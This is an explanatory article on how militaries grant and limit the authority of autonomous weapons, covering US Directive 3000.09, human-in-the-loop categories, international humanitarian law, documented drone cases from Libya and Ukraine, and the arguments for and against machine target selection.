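# Authority and human override for autonomous AI in military and security roles

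## What does it mean to give a machine authority to use force?

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Weapons that arguably fit this definition predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radar emitters without a pilot guiding it. The United States has had a written policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. States have discussed them at the United Nations since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. Armed forces and security services are now giving machines more of the work of finding, choosing and attacking targets.

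A weapon that fires by itself, like a soldier, acts on authority that comes from someone else. A person acting under orders switches it on, and it can then use force within certain limits without anyone making a further decision. This authority is a permission that people give and can take back. It does not imply that the machine has rank, judgment or duties of its own.

### What a system can do, what it may do, and who answers for it

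Public debate about autonomous weapons often conflates a system's technical capacity, the permission its users have given it, and the responsibility for what it does. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives an example of a system that can do more than its users permit. The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks as a swarm. Anduril has marketed them as able to fly the whole mission while an operator watches and steps in if something goes wrong. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that the drone finds a potential target and the operator must still decide whether to attack. So a drone that could plausibly count as an autonomous weapon reportedly works as a semi-autonomous one because its makers and users have chosen to run it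 that way. They could presumably change this later with new orders and perhaps different software.

The same gap makes it hard to classify a weapon from the outside. A 2021 UN report described how forces in Libya used the Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, against logistics convoys and retreating fighters with no data link between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator performs its strike missions. Examining the drone alone can't settle the disagreement, because the answer also depends on what the people who launched it had set it to do.

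Official policy leaves responsibility for the use of force with people. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the current version of the directive, requires those who authorise a weapon's use, direct its use or operate it to act with care and within the law. These people must also try to prevent an "unintended engagement", which means force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, or collateral damage beyond what the law and their orders allow. A malfunction can cause one, but so can a weapon that works as designed if the person who activated it set its limits badly. The department's AI principles also keep its personnel responsible for developing, deploying and using the technology.

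### The grant of authority

This subject is mostly about those limits. A grant of authority consists of five choices: which targets the machine may use force against, where, for how long, how much force it may use, and who can withdraw the permission.

Take a rapid-firing gun that defends a warship against missiles. A missile that comes in low over the sea may leave the crew only seconds, so the gun has an automatic mode in which radar and software detect the threat, aim and fire. This is a familiar and fairly uncontroversial kind of autonomy. The U.S. Department of Defense has a specific provision for operator-supervised systems that protect crewed platforms against "time-critical or saturation attacks", and it exempts them from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass. For an imaginary but realistic gun of this kind, the five choices might look like this:

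- **Targets.** The gun may fire at incoming missiles, and perhaps at small drones. The American exemption covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment as opposed to people. The captain does not pick out a particular missile in advance. The permission covers anything that matches a description, such as an object of a certain speed and height on a course towards the ship.
- **Place.** The gun covers the few kilometres around the ship that its rounds can reach, minus any sector where a friendly vessel is sailing.
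- **Duration.** The automatic mode is on while the ship faces a threat, and off in port or while the ship's own helicopter is landing.
- **Level of force.** A gun offers little choice here beyond the length of a burst, but the captain may want the crew to try jamming or decoys first. The directive applies to non-lethal and non-kinetic force as well as to bullets and explosives.
- **Withdrawal.** The operator at the console can stop the gun, the captain can order it off, and so can the captain's superiors.

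These choices depend on one another. A loose description of the target is tolerable when the gun can fire only across a few kilometres of open water and a sailor sits beside the off switch. Mounting the same gun on a truck at the edge of a town and leaving it on for a month gives it far more authority, even though its hardware and software are unchanged.

Limits on time and place also need a rule for what the weapon does when it reaches them. A U.S. Department of Defense directive requires a system to complete its engagements within a timeframe and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. The department also wants controls that a trained operator can readily understand, with clear procedures for turning functions on and off. These provisions make up most of a grant of authority,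 though the directive does not use that term.

### The kill chain, and where a person can stand in it

Armed forces use the term "kill chain" for the sequence from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, uses a common six-step version. A sensor detects something (find), and the force works out where and what it is (fix) and keeps it in view (track). A person or machine selects it for attack and chooses a weapon (target). The weapon fires (engage), and the force checks the result and whether it needs to fire again (assess).

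People can do all of this, and often still do most of it. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian drone strike. Each drone has a pilot, another operator watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack. In total, it takes three to six people for one small drone to hit one target.

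As machines take over steps, the person can end up in one of three positions.

A person may approve each attack. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones' software let them adjust their flight after losing the radio link, identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact without a further command. The operators therefore kept the "target" step but left much of the "engage" step to the drones.

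A person may instead supervise the machine, with the power to stop it. The sailor at the console of the ship's gun has this role. The gun runs the whole chain and fires unless the sailor stops it.

A person may also have no role after launch. Someone who launches a Harpy to hunt for radars makes every human decision beforehand, by choosing the area, the time and the type of emitter.

Writers on the subject call these positions "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". The labels are useful, but they describe only the person's place in the process, not how much that person knows or how long he or she has to decide. The Australian article describes a commander at 2:47 in the morning who receives a recommended target from an ally's AI model. Intelligence staff whom the commander has never met spent sixteen hours building the case. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike,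 and the legal officer has thirty of them to give advice. This commander is fully "in the loop", since no strike happens without the commander's approval. But other people and the model did the work from "find" to just before "engage", and the commander cannot fully audit the model.

### The three categories of Directive 3000.09

The US categories follow the same positions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches them to the loop terms and says they depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on technical sophistication, so a simple weapon can be autonomous and a very advanced one semi-autonomous.

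| Category | Who selects the target | Where the person stands | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | A person, who picks individual targets or a specific group | In the loop | A homing missile that an operator fires at a chosen aircraft |
| Operator-supervised system | The weapon, while an operator watches and can stop it | On the loop | The ship's gun in automatic mode |
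| Autonomous weapon system without supervision | The weapon | Out of the loop | Arguably the Harpy |

The directive classifies an operator-supervised system as a type of autonomous weapon system, one designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. It is therefore slightly wrong to describe the three categories as successive levels, as people often do. The most important distinction is who selects the target, which separates the first row of the table from the other two.

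It is not always clear which targets a person has selected, because an operator may select a group. The U.S. Department of Defense accepts "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as a specific target group but rejects a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a person has still selected those targets, and therefore which category the weapon is in. The department's directive does not resolve the case.

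"Fire and forget" homing missiles raise a similar difficulty. The operator launches the missile, and its seeker switches on later, near the target. The department counts such a missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The category therefore depends partly on how the crew uses the missile.

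The directive does not cover mines, autonomous cyber capabilities, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or unarmed vehicles. Whether it covers targeting software is less clear. According to CSIS's paper, programs that fuse sensor feeds and assign targets to drones can themselves "select and engage" in the directive's terms, even though most readers picture the drone as the weapon. The paper recommends that the definition name such software. The definition may change, since the White House ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, but no report of a published update had appeared by early December.

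### Three phrases for human control

Categories describe a person's role. Governments have also produced several competing phrases for how much human involvement there should be.

The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The U.S. Department of Defense requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to make it possible for commanders and operators to exercise such judgment. The department deliberately leaves "appropriate" undefined. A 2018 US government paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, called the word "a flexible term" because the right amount of judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. "Judgment" means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander can make all of these decisions before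 launch, so a weapon with no human in the loop can satisfy the standard.

States that want a firmer standard use the phrase "meaningful human control". According to The Cove, 42 states backed it in a joint statement in September 2025 to the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that discusses autonomous weapons. Australia was not among them. The phrase means that people must have enough understanding, time and power to really decide on the use of force. Its supporters do not all agree on how much is enough.

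The draft text that the Group of Governmental Experts has been negotiating uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase is probably a compromise. It combines "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term that the 42 states prefer, and leaves how much of each is needed to depend on the context.

Other bodies describe the human role in their own terms. Britain's defence ministry uses "appropriate human oversight" in its rules on AI, while its wider policy refers to "meaningful human control", achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

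None of these phrases has an agreed meaning, partly because each relies on an adjective whose meaning depends on the circumstances. Some concern what a machine technically allows a person to do and others concern military policy, as Just Security notes, but people use them interchangeably. And in a forum that works by consensus, no state can impose its own reading on the rest. Two reasonable readers could disagree even about the ship's gun. One might find meaningful human control because the captain chooses the targets, sectors and hours, and a sailor can switch the gun off. Another might find none because no one can assess a particular missile in the seconds available.

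### Orders and law around the grant

Whatever phrase a state prefers, its weapons operate inside an older structure of orders and law.

The chain of command is the line of people through whom orders and responsibility pass. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines it as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control towards a lawful objective. For the ship's gun, the chain runs from the political leadership through the fleet commander to the captain and the sailor at the console, and does not include the gun itself. Each person in the chain can pass on only the authority they hold, so a captain whose superiors have forbidden automatic fire cannot authorize the gun to fire automatically.

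Rules of engagement are the orders that set when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. They are often stricter than the law, but they cannot permit what the law forbids. A navy might allow automatic fire in a war zone and require a human decision for every shot on a peacetime patrol. Each country issues its own rules, which complicates matters when allies share software. The article on The Cove proposes that legal officers ask, among other questions, whether Australia's own rules authorise a strike, whatever standard an ally has built into the tool.

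International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict. It does not govern ordinary police work, where human rights law and domestic law apply. Its main rules on attacks appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, and in customary law that binds states outside the treaty as well. Three duties form the core:

- **Distinction.** Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.
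- **Proportionality.** Attackers may not go ahead if they expect incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precaution.** Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that reduce the harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

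On the open ocean, the crew of the ship's gun can meet these legal duties fairly easily, since an incoming missile is plainly a military object and few civilians are nearby. In a busy strait with airliners overhead, the captain has to meet most of them in advance by setting the target description, the blocked sectors and the hours of automatic fire, because the crew will have only seconds to change these settings once a missile is on its way.

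## What authority do autonomous systems hold today?

The US Navy has carried Phalanx, the best-known real version of the ship's gun, since 1980. This radar-guided 20 mm gun can search for an incoming missile, track it and fire without a command for each burst. The US Army mounts the same gun on trailers to shoot down rockets and mortar shells fired at its bases. As in the earlier example, the crew sets the hours and the blocked sectors, and the machine selects the threats.

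Navies and manufacturers describe that division of labour openly, so nobody seriously disputes it. The authority is also narrow because the gun has a short range and hardly anything except a missile approaches a warship at a missile's speed. Longer-range defences have more opportunity for error. American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Ukraine now uses cheap interceptor drones for some of its air defence. It first fought Russia's long-range Shahed attack drones with machine guns, jamming and missiles, then added human-piloted interceptors in August 2025. AI-driven systems had destroyed dozens of Russian drones by June 2026, according to *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (Varenikova, 2026). That is a small number compared with the roughly 5,300 Shahed-type drones Russia launched in October 2025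 alone, by CSIS's count.

### Harpy and other radar hunters

Unlike a ship's gun, a Harpy can search for its target. Once the crew has launched it, no one checks the radar it picks before it attacks. There is good evidence that the weapon is designed this way, since Israel has built and exported it for three decades, but much less is public about individual strikes.

Many people tolerate such wide authority because of the target description. Few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, so the signal helps considerably in distinguishing military objects from civilian ones. But the crew cannot tell from the signal who is next to the antenna, and has to establish that before launch.

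Russia has started to build something similar from a much cheaper drone. The Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026) lists parts of a passive radar seeker from Geran-2 drones, the Russian version of the Shahed. The seeker homes in on radar emissions, and the agency says Russia began installing it to find and attack Ukrainian radars and anti-aircraft missile systems. This account comes from one side in the war, and recovered parts are better evidence of what a drone could do than of what its crew allowed it to do.

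### Finishing an attack without a radio link

Drones in Ukraine have gained more authority mainly because of jamming. Most small drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, and the link tends to fail near the target, where the jammers are. Both sides have therefore added software that takes over for the final approach.

The clearest example is the Russian Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the operator finds a target on the video feed and locks onto it. Software on the drone then tracks the target as a moving, high-contrast object in the camera image, without recognising it as a tank or truck, and corrects the flight path. The attack continues even if the link to the operator drops.

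The person selects the target, and the drone only steers towards it. Once the link fails, nobody can call the drone off if, for example, a bus pulls up beside the target. The software follows contrast and motion, so in principle it could also switch to a neighbouring object.

Many drones now in use have this modest kind of authority. The function is standard on all mass-produced Molniya variants. The basic Molniya reportedly cost about $300 at first, against about $50,000 for the Lancet, an established Russian attack drone with similar abilities. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched around 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets. Ukrainian developers sell target recognition and last-mile guidance as add-on software for many kinds of drone, as CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes.

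The evidence that these functions exist is strong, but claims about particular attacks deserve more suspicion. The Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, said it had hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, which suggested that software was steering the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked like a human pilot's. One Lancet operator did describe an AI aid called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach after he switches it on.

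In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service launched drones from trucks near Russian airfields. Their software could rank several targets, not just follow one as the Molniya's does. The software therefore had some influence over which aircraft the drones hit, but people had already limited the choice to military aircraft parked on a military airfield. Most public information about the software's role comes from the Ukrainian side, which had strong reasons to publicize it.

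### Drones reported to choose their own targets

Four cases come up repeatedly as evidence that drones have already selected and attacked people or objects by themselves, but some are much stronger than others.

The Kargu-2 in Libya is the oldest case of a drone said to have acted alone, and probably the weakest. The argument rests largely on the drone's lack of a data link, and its manufacturer, STM, denies that it acted alone. But a Molniya drone that has lost its signal also has no link, even though a person chose its target. Without the software or launch settings from a recovered Kargu-2, the question will probably stay open.

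The second case is a Ukrainian trial near Bakhmut in 2024, which became public only in June 2026. Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front, where the drones switched into what their maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, called "Terminator mode" and were to attack anything they detected in a set area. People chose only the area and the time. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

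If this account is right, the drones had very broad authority. But it comes from the head of a drone company, speaking at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy hosted. The deaths were also inferred from piloted drones that flew over afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". A Ukrainian commander said that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems in which people make the key decisions (InternetUA, *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, 2026). Both statements can be true, since the trial was apparently a one-off.

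There is better physical evidence for the V2U, a Russian attack drone that first appeared in February 2025. It carries up to three kilograms of explosive and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer for robots and cameras. The computer reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely available neural network for detecting objects in images. Russian crews choose a route and an area, and the drone is supposed to search for a target and attack it. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system with the V2U.

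The most striking V2U incident is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it first appears. In May 2025, seven of the drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting a cluster of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. But a person could have redirected them, because V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 still had mobile-phone modems. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025) described one that used a Ukrainian operator's SIM card and allowed a pilot to fly it by video. The idea that the drones coordinate by recognising markings on each other's wings is also an inference from images, as CSIS acknowledges.

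The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 are stronger evidence because they had no modem or other external communications, so no one could have piloted them remotely. People could still have programmed the targets before launch, but the lack of communications and the recognition software together make it more likely that the drones selected targets on board.

Experts still disagree on what to call this. An earlier assessment, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, held that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that the V2U comes closest. This seems to contradict CSIS's finding about the V2U because the two use different standards. *Defining Autonomy* describes a drone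 that takes a goal, plans its own route, finds a target and works out how to strike it, while the American definition of an autonomous weapon requires only that the drone select and engage targets itself.

The fourth case is the best documented. On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone exploded beside a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed Oleksii Svirin, Roman Karpii and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once close, it chose its own aim point, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise.

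Investigators found an Nvidia module and no antennas in the drone. Because the module was unencrypted, they could read the terrain images the drone used for navigation and the code that listed its target types. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the part was a Jetson Orin, and said it does not sell the product in Russia but that resellers offer it widely. All information about what the software did comes from Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them. Even so, readable code is much better evidence than a missing radio link. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, called this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system, as The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also noted.

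It is less clear whether the drone was "fully autonomous", as the headline *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) describes it. A person chose to attack the civilian gas station. Under the American definitions, the drone was arguably semi-autonomous if its operator selected a specific group of targets, such as the tanks at that address, and it was autonomous if it would have attacked any propane tank in the neighbourhood. The deaths had little to do with target selection. The drone failed to get around a building, hit a wall and exploded, which a drone flying to fixed coordinates could also have done.

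More such cases seem likely. In November 2026 Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reported Jetson Orin computers in several types of Russian strike weapon with machine vision. Ukraine's intelligence agency had already found one in a new cruise missile, but wrote only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. That caution is appropriate, because the presence of a computer that costs a few hundred dollars proves that a weapon can recognise things but is little evidence of what its users permit it to do.

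### How quickly could a restriction disappear?

Anduril's Altius drone reportedly waits for approval even though it may not technically need it. This shows that a military can buy an advanced drone without giving it all the authority it is capable of using. It is less clear how long a military would keep such a restriction if a war were going badly.

How quickly a restriction on a drone's autonomy can be changed depends on whether it is an order or part of the software. A commander with the right authority can change an order with a message. If the software requires an operator's approval, the company has to write and test an update and the operators have to learn the new procedure, which takes longer but doesn't require a new drone. The senior review that US policy requires for most autonomous weapons adds further delay, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military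 need.

The war in Ukraine gives a rough idea of how quickly weapons can become more autonomous. Judging by the drones Ukraine recovered, Russia's V2U lost its modem within about three months. Kokhanovskyy's quadcopters changed mode in mid-flight. Neither army had to satisfy anything like the American review, so these times are closer to minimums than forecasts. But they suggest that the technical change is quick, and that paperwork, testing and reluctance cause most of the delay.

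Just Security reads current American policy as not authorising any fully autonomous offensive weapon. It found no reports of one in use, but also no official statement that there are none. Some projects could later produce one, including Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis.

### Software that proposes and never fires

Much military AI has no weapon attached and leaves the decision to a person. It sorts sensor feeds, marks and ranks possible targets, matches them with available weapons or drafts a plan. The main American system is Maven Smart System, software for intelligence and targeting. According to CSIS, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a program of record in March 2026, which gives it an established place in the Pentagon's plans and budget. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made for soldiers in the Donbas. It now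 combines drone video, satellite data, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send through chatbots.

The United States reportedly used AI in its 2026 war with Iran to automate or advise on steps of the kill chain before and after weapons fire. Just Security cites the war as an example but does not name the systems, count the targets or describe how people checked them, so its account is evidence of little more than the practice's existence.

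Targeting software can shape a decision without making it. Suppose a program analyzes a day of surveillance over a city and gives an officer a ranked list of forty possible targets. The officer can reject any of them, but the program has already excluded thousands of other objects, selected the evidence shown for each target, and determined which targets come up first, while there is still time and ammunition. If the program has mislabelled a school as a command post, the officer may approve it as a target in good faith. Israel's Lavender system, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, is the most disputed example.

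Programs that list targets for an officer to approve tend to fall outside weapon rules. Directive 3000.09 requires special review for systems that select and engage targets. When an officer approves a target from the list, the officer has formally selected it, and an ordinary guided bomb then goes where its crew sends it. On this reading, neither the program nor the bomb is an autonomous weapon, even if the officer spent twenty seconds on the choice.

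The people who approve and carry out the strike still have their ordinary legal duties. The June 2026 White House memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor the results and correct them. But the law of armed conflict sets no minimum time for checking a proposed target, and a general duty to monitor results is a weaker safeguard than a review before use.

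Advising and acting will get harder to separate as the software does more. Scale AI promotes what it calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents "plan, test, and execute, multi-step actions" alongside commanders. A program that only proposes a target is advising, but whatever its users call it, one that also sends the target to a drone and launches the drone while a person watches a screen does the work of an operator-supervised weapon.

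### Numbers, and a new American command

Drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to CSIS, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of them a month. Only some of these drones' work is autonomous. Automatic target recognition and help with navigation are routine. Target selection by the machine still looks experimental, though outsiders may well be undercounting it, because a drone that hits its target destroys most of the evidence and investigators learn the most from those that fail to explode.

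The United States wants similar numbers. The Pentagon set up a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million, then requested about $54 billion for the group for fiscal year 2027. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star commander (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The plan is to combine buying drones with using them, so that frontline units and engineers can adapt the designs quickly. Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also create its own component command.

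The Autonomous Warfare Command does not fully exist yet. A November 30 Pentagon memo obtained by Vincent sets deadlines of January 7, 2027 for nominating a commander and October 1, 2027 for an initial capability (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new unified combatant command needs legislation, and Pentagon officials plan to consult Congress by the end of December. If Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

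The mission they describe is to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems in quantity and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive things with cheap ones. That mission would fit both drones that people steer by hand and drones that pick their own targets. Directive 3000.09 and commanders' orders still determine which kind is used.

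## How much authority should autonomous systems have in war?

Hardly anyone objects to a warship's gun that fires at missiles by itself, while a drone that attacks whatever it detects in a marked area has almost no public defenders. Most of the argument is about weapons between these two, such as a swarm that hunts tanks. People who would give such weapons wide authority mostly cite military need, though some also expect machines to break the law less often than soldiers do. Opponents doubt that a machine can apply the law at all, and some think it would be wrong for a machine to choose to kill a person even if it could apply the law.

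### The case for wide authority

The oldest argument for giving autonomous systems more authority is speed. A crew that insisted on approving every shot at a group of incoming missiles would probably lose the ship. Advocates of wider authority extend the argument to attack, saying that a side whose drones wait for an operator will lose to one whose drones choose targets in a fraction of a second. The argument is weaker for attack, because an attacker usually picks the moment and can often wait a minute, whereas a defender must act before the missile hits.

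If two opposing forces both respond at machine speed, one false detection could lead to an exchange of fire before anyone notices. The need to respond quickly is a good reason to let machines shoot down missiles, but a much weaker reason to let them choose which headquarters to bomb.

Jamming is a reason to give drones a different kind of authority, to continue an attack after losing the radio link. If a drone must give up whenever it loses the link, any jammer protects the targets near it. But a drone can get around most jamming without choosing its own target. The operator of a Russian Molniya, for example, locks onto the target before the link fails. Letting the machine select targets adds most where no link reaches at all, such as when a drone flies hundreds of kilometres to look for a mobile missile launcher. An army that flies such missions gains a real capability but accepts that nobody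 can call the drone off.

Autonomy may also save the lives of a force's own soldiers. Drone crews work near the front, where the enemy hunts them. But remote control already keeps many soldiers out of danger, so the gain from autonomy is probably smaller than advocates suggest. Much of that gain is saved labour. The law limits how far a commander may protect troops by shifting risk onto civilians, although lawyers disagree about where that limit lies.

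Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the fullest case for armed robots in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He starts with how people behave in war. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about one in ten admitted unnecessarily hitting a civilian or damaging civilian property. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that all non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. Arkin blames much of this on fear, anger, revenge and the habit of taking new information as proof of what one already expects. A robot has no such feelings and does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire in a doubtful case where a frightened soldier would shoot.

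Arkin's safeguard is an "ethical governor", software that sits between the robot's decision to fire and the weapon. It compares each proposed shot with prohibitions that programmers have taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the shot if any of them applies. It also blocks the shot if no order requires the attack, so the robot holds fire by default. If the shot passes both tests, the software looks for the weapon and aim point that would achieve the attack's goal with the least expected harm to civilians. His team tested the governor in simulation. In one scenario, based on a real episode in Afghanistan, a drone found fighters gathered in a cemetery and the governor withheld fire because the site was off limits.

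Arkin thinks robots could eventually do better than soldiers, though still imperfectly, and he has supported a moratorium until they do. Some governments make a similar argument less cautiously. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said at a September 2026 meeting that autonomous weapons had big advantages for humanitarian law and that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions.

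Testing Arkin's claim would require error rates for soldiers and machines in the same situations, which armed forces do not publish. He also compares a robot given lawful orders with soldiers who sometimes break theirs. Someone sent the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia to a gas station, so its lack of fear or anger did not protect them. A flaw in software also affects every copy, unlike one soldier's panic.

 

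The best reply to Arkin is that his governor does not need an autonomous weapon. A force could install the same software on a weapon that a person fires, where it could block unlawful shots but not fire any itself. This would provide most of the humanitarian benefit without giving the software authority to fire.

### The case against

The main legal objection concerns distinction and proportionality. Software can learn to recognize a tank, but whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a farmer guarding his sheep or a soldier trying to surrender depends on what he is doing and what he intends. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit. A program may be able to estimate how many people are in a building, but the building's military value depends on the plan for the campaign, which may have changed that morning.

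Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the machine need not make these judgements because the commander makes them beforehand for a particular area and time, as an artillery commander does. They add that recognition software keeps improving, so a ban based on what machines cannot do may lose its justification. The argument about the commander is good for a short attack on open ground. It weakens the longer the weapon operates and the more roads the area contains, because the scene is more likely to have changed between the commander's judgement and the weapon firing.

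Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified, and that people therefore have a duty not to delegate the decision. Better software would not remove this objection. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called in 2013 for national moratoria on autonomous weapons. He later argued that letting a machine select a person to kill treats that person as an object and leaves them no chance to appeal to anyone's humanity.

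Critics of the dignity argument point out that artillery crews don't consider each soldier they kill individually either. They also ask whether a civilian would accept a higher risk of death to have a human make the decision. Asaro and Heyns can answer that somebody at least decided to shell that position at that moment. But somebody also decides to launch an autonomous drone, so the difference is one of degree, and the dignity argument is strongest when the machine selects individual people long after launch.

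Heyns also warned that war becomes easier to start when fewer of a state's own soldiers die in it. Armour, cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones have the same effect, and states accept them. A country under invasion has good reason to want cheap weapons, but the aggressor can buy them too. Heyns's warning is at least as relevant to how many weapons states build as to how much authority they give them. Critics also raise the responsibility gap, the concern that no one may be accountable for what an autonomous weapon does, which would matter even if machines made fewer mistakes than people.

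Together, these arguments make a good case for using autonomous systems against missiles and a fairly good one for using them against military equipment away from civilians. The case for using them against people is poor, since both the legal and the moral objections are strongest there.

### The Red Cross proposal

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop humanitarian law, has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand and predict, and to limit all others. The limits would cover the type of target and the duration, area and scale of use. The ICRC would also keep these weapons away from civilians and require supervision by people who can step in and switch them off.

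The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains draft wording for the ban on targeting people. The ban would cover any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine ban treaty. It would also cover weapons whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

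For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants to limit targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other things become lawful targets only through their use or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning and ordinary passengers in the afternoon. A tank remains a military objective all day, but a drone with the bus on its target list could strike when it is carrying ordinary passengers.

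An obvious objection to the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is that enemy soldiers are lawful targets, and the ban would protect them from one weapon but not from shells. The ICRC accepts that its proposal goes beyond existing law. Its answer about surrender is persuasive, since soldiers gain protection by surrendering and a tank cannot, but the distinction is less clear than it looks because tanks have crews. The proposal also depends on software that someone could retrain to recognise people, and the ICRC warns that armed groups and states may modify such weapons. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a December 3 post on its law blog, calls on states to revisit the ban.

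### Senior review under Directive 3000.09

The United States relies on an approval procedure instead of prohibitions. A Department of Defense directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

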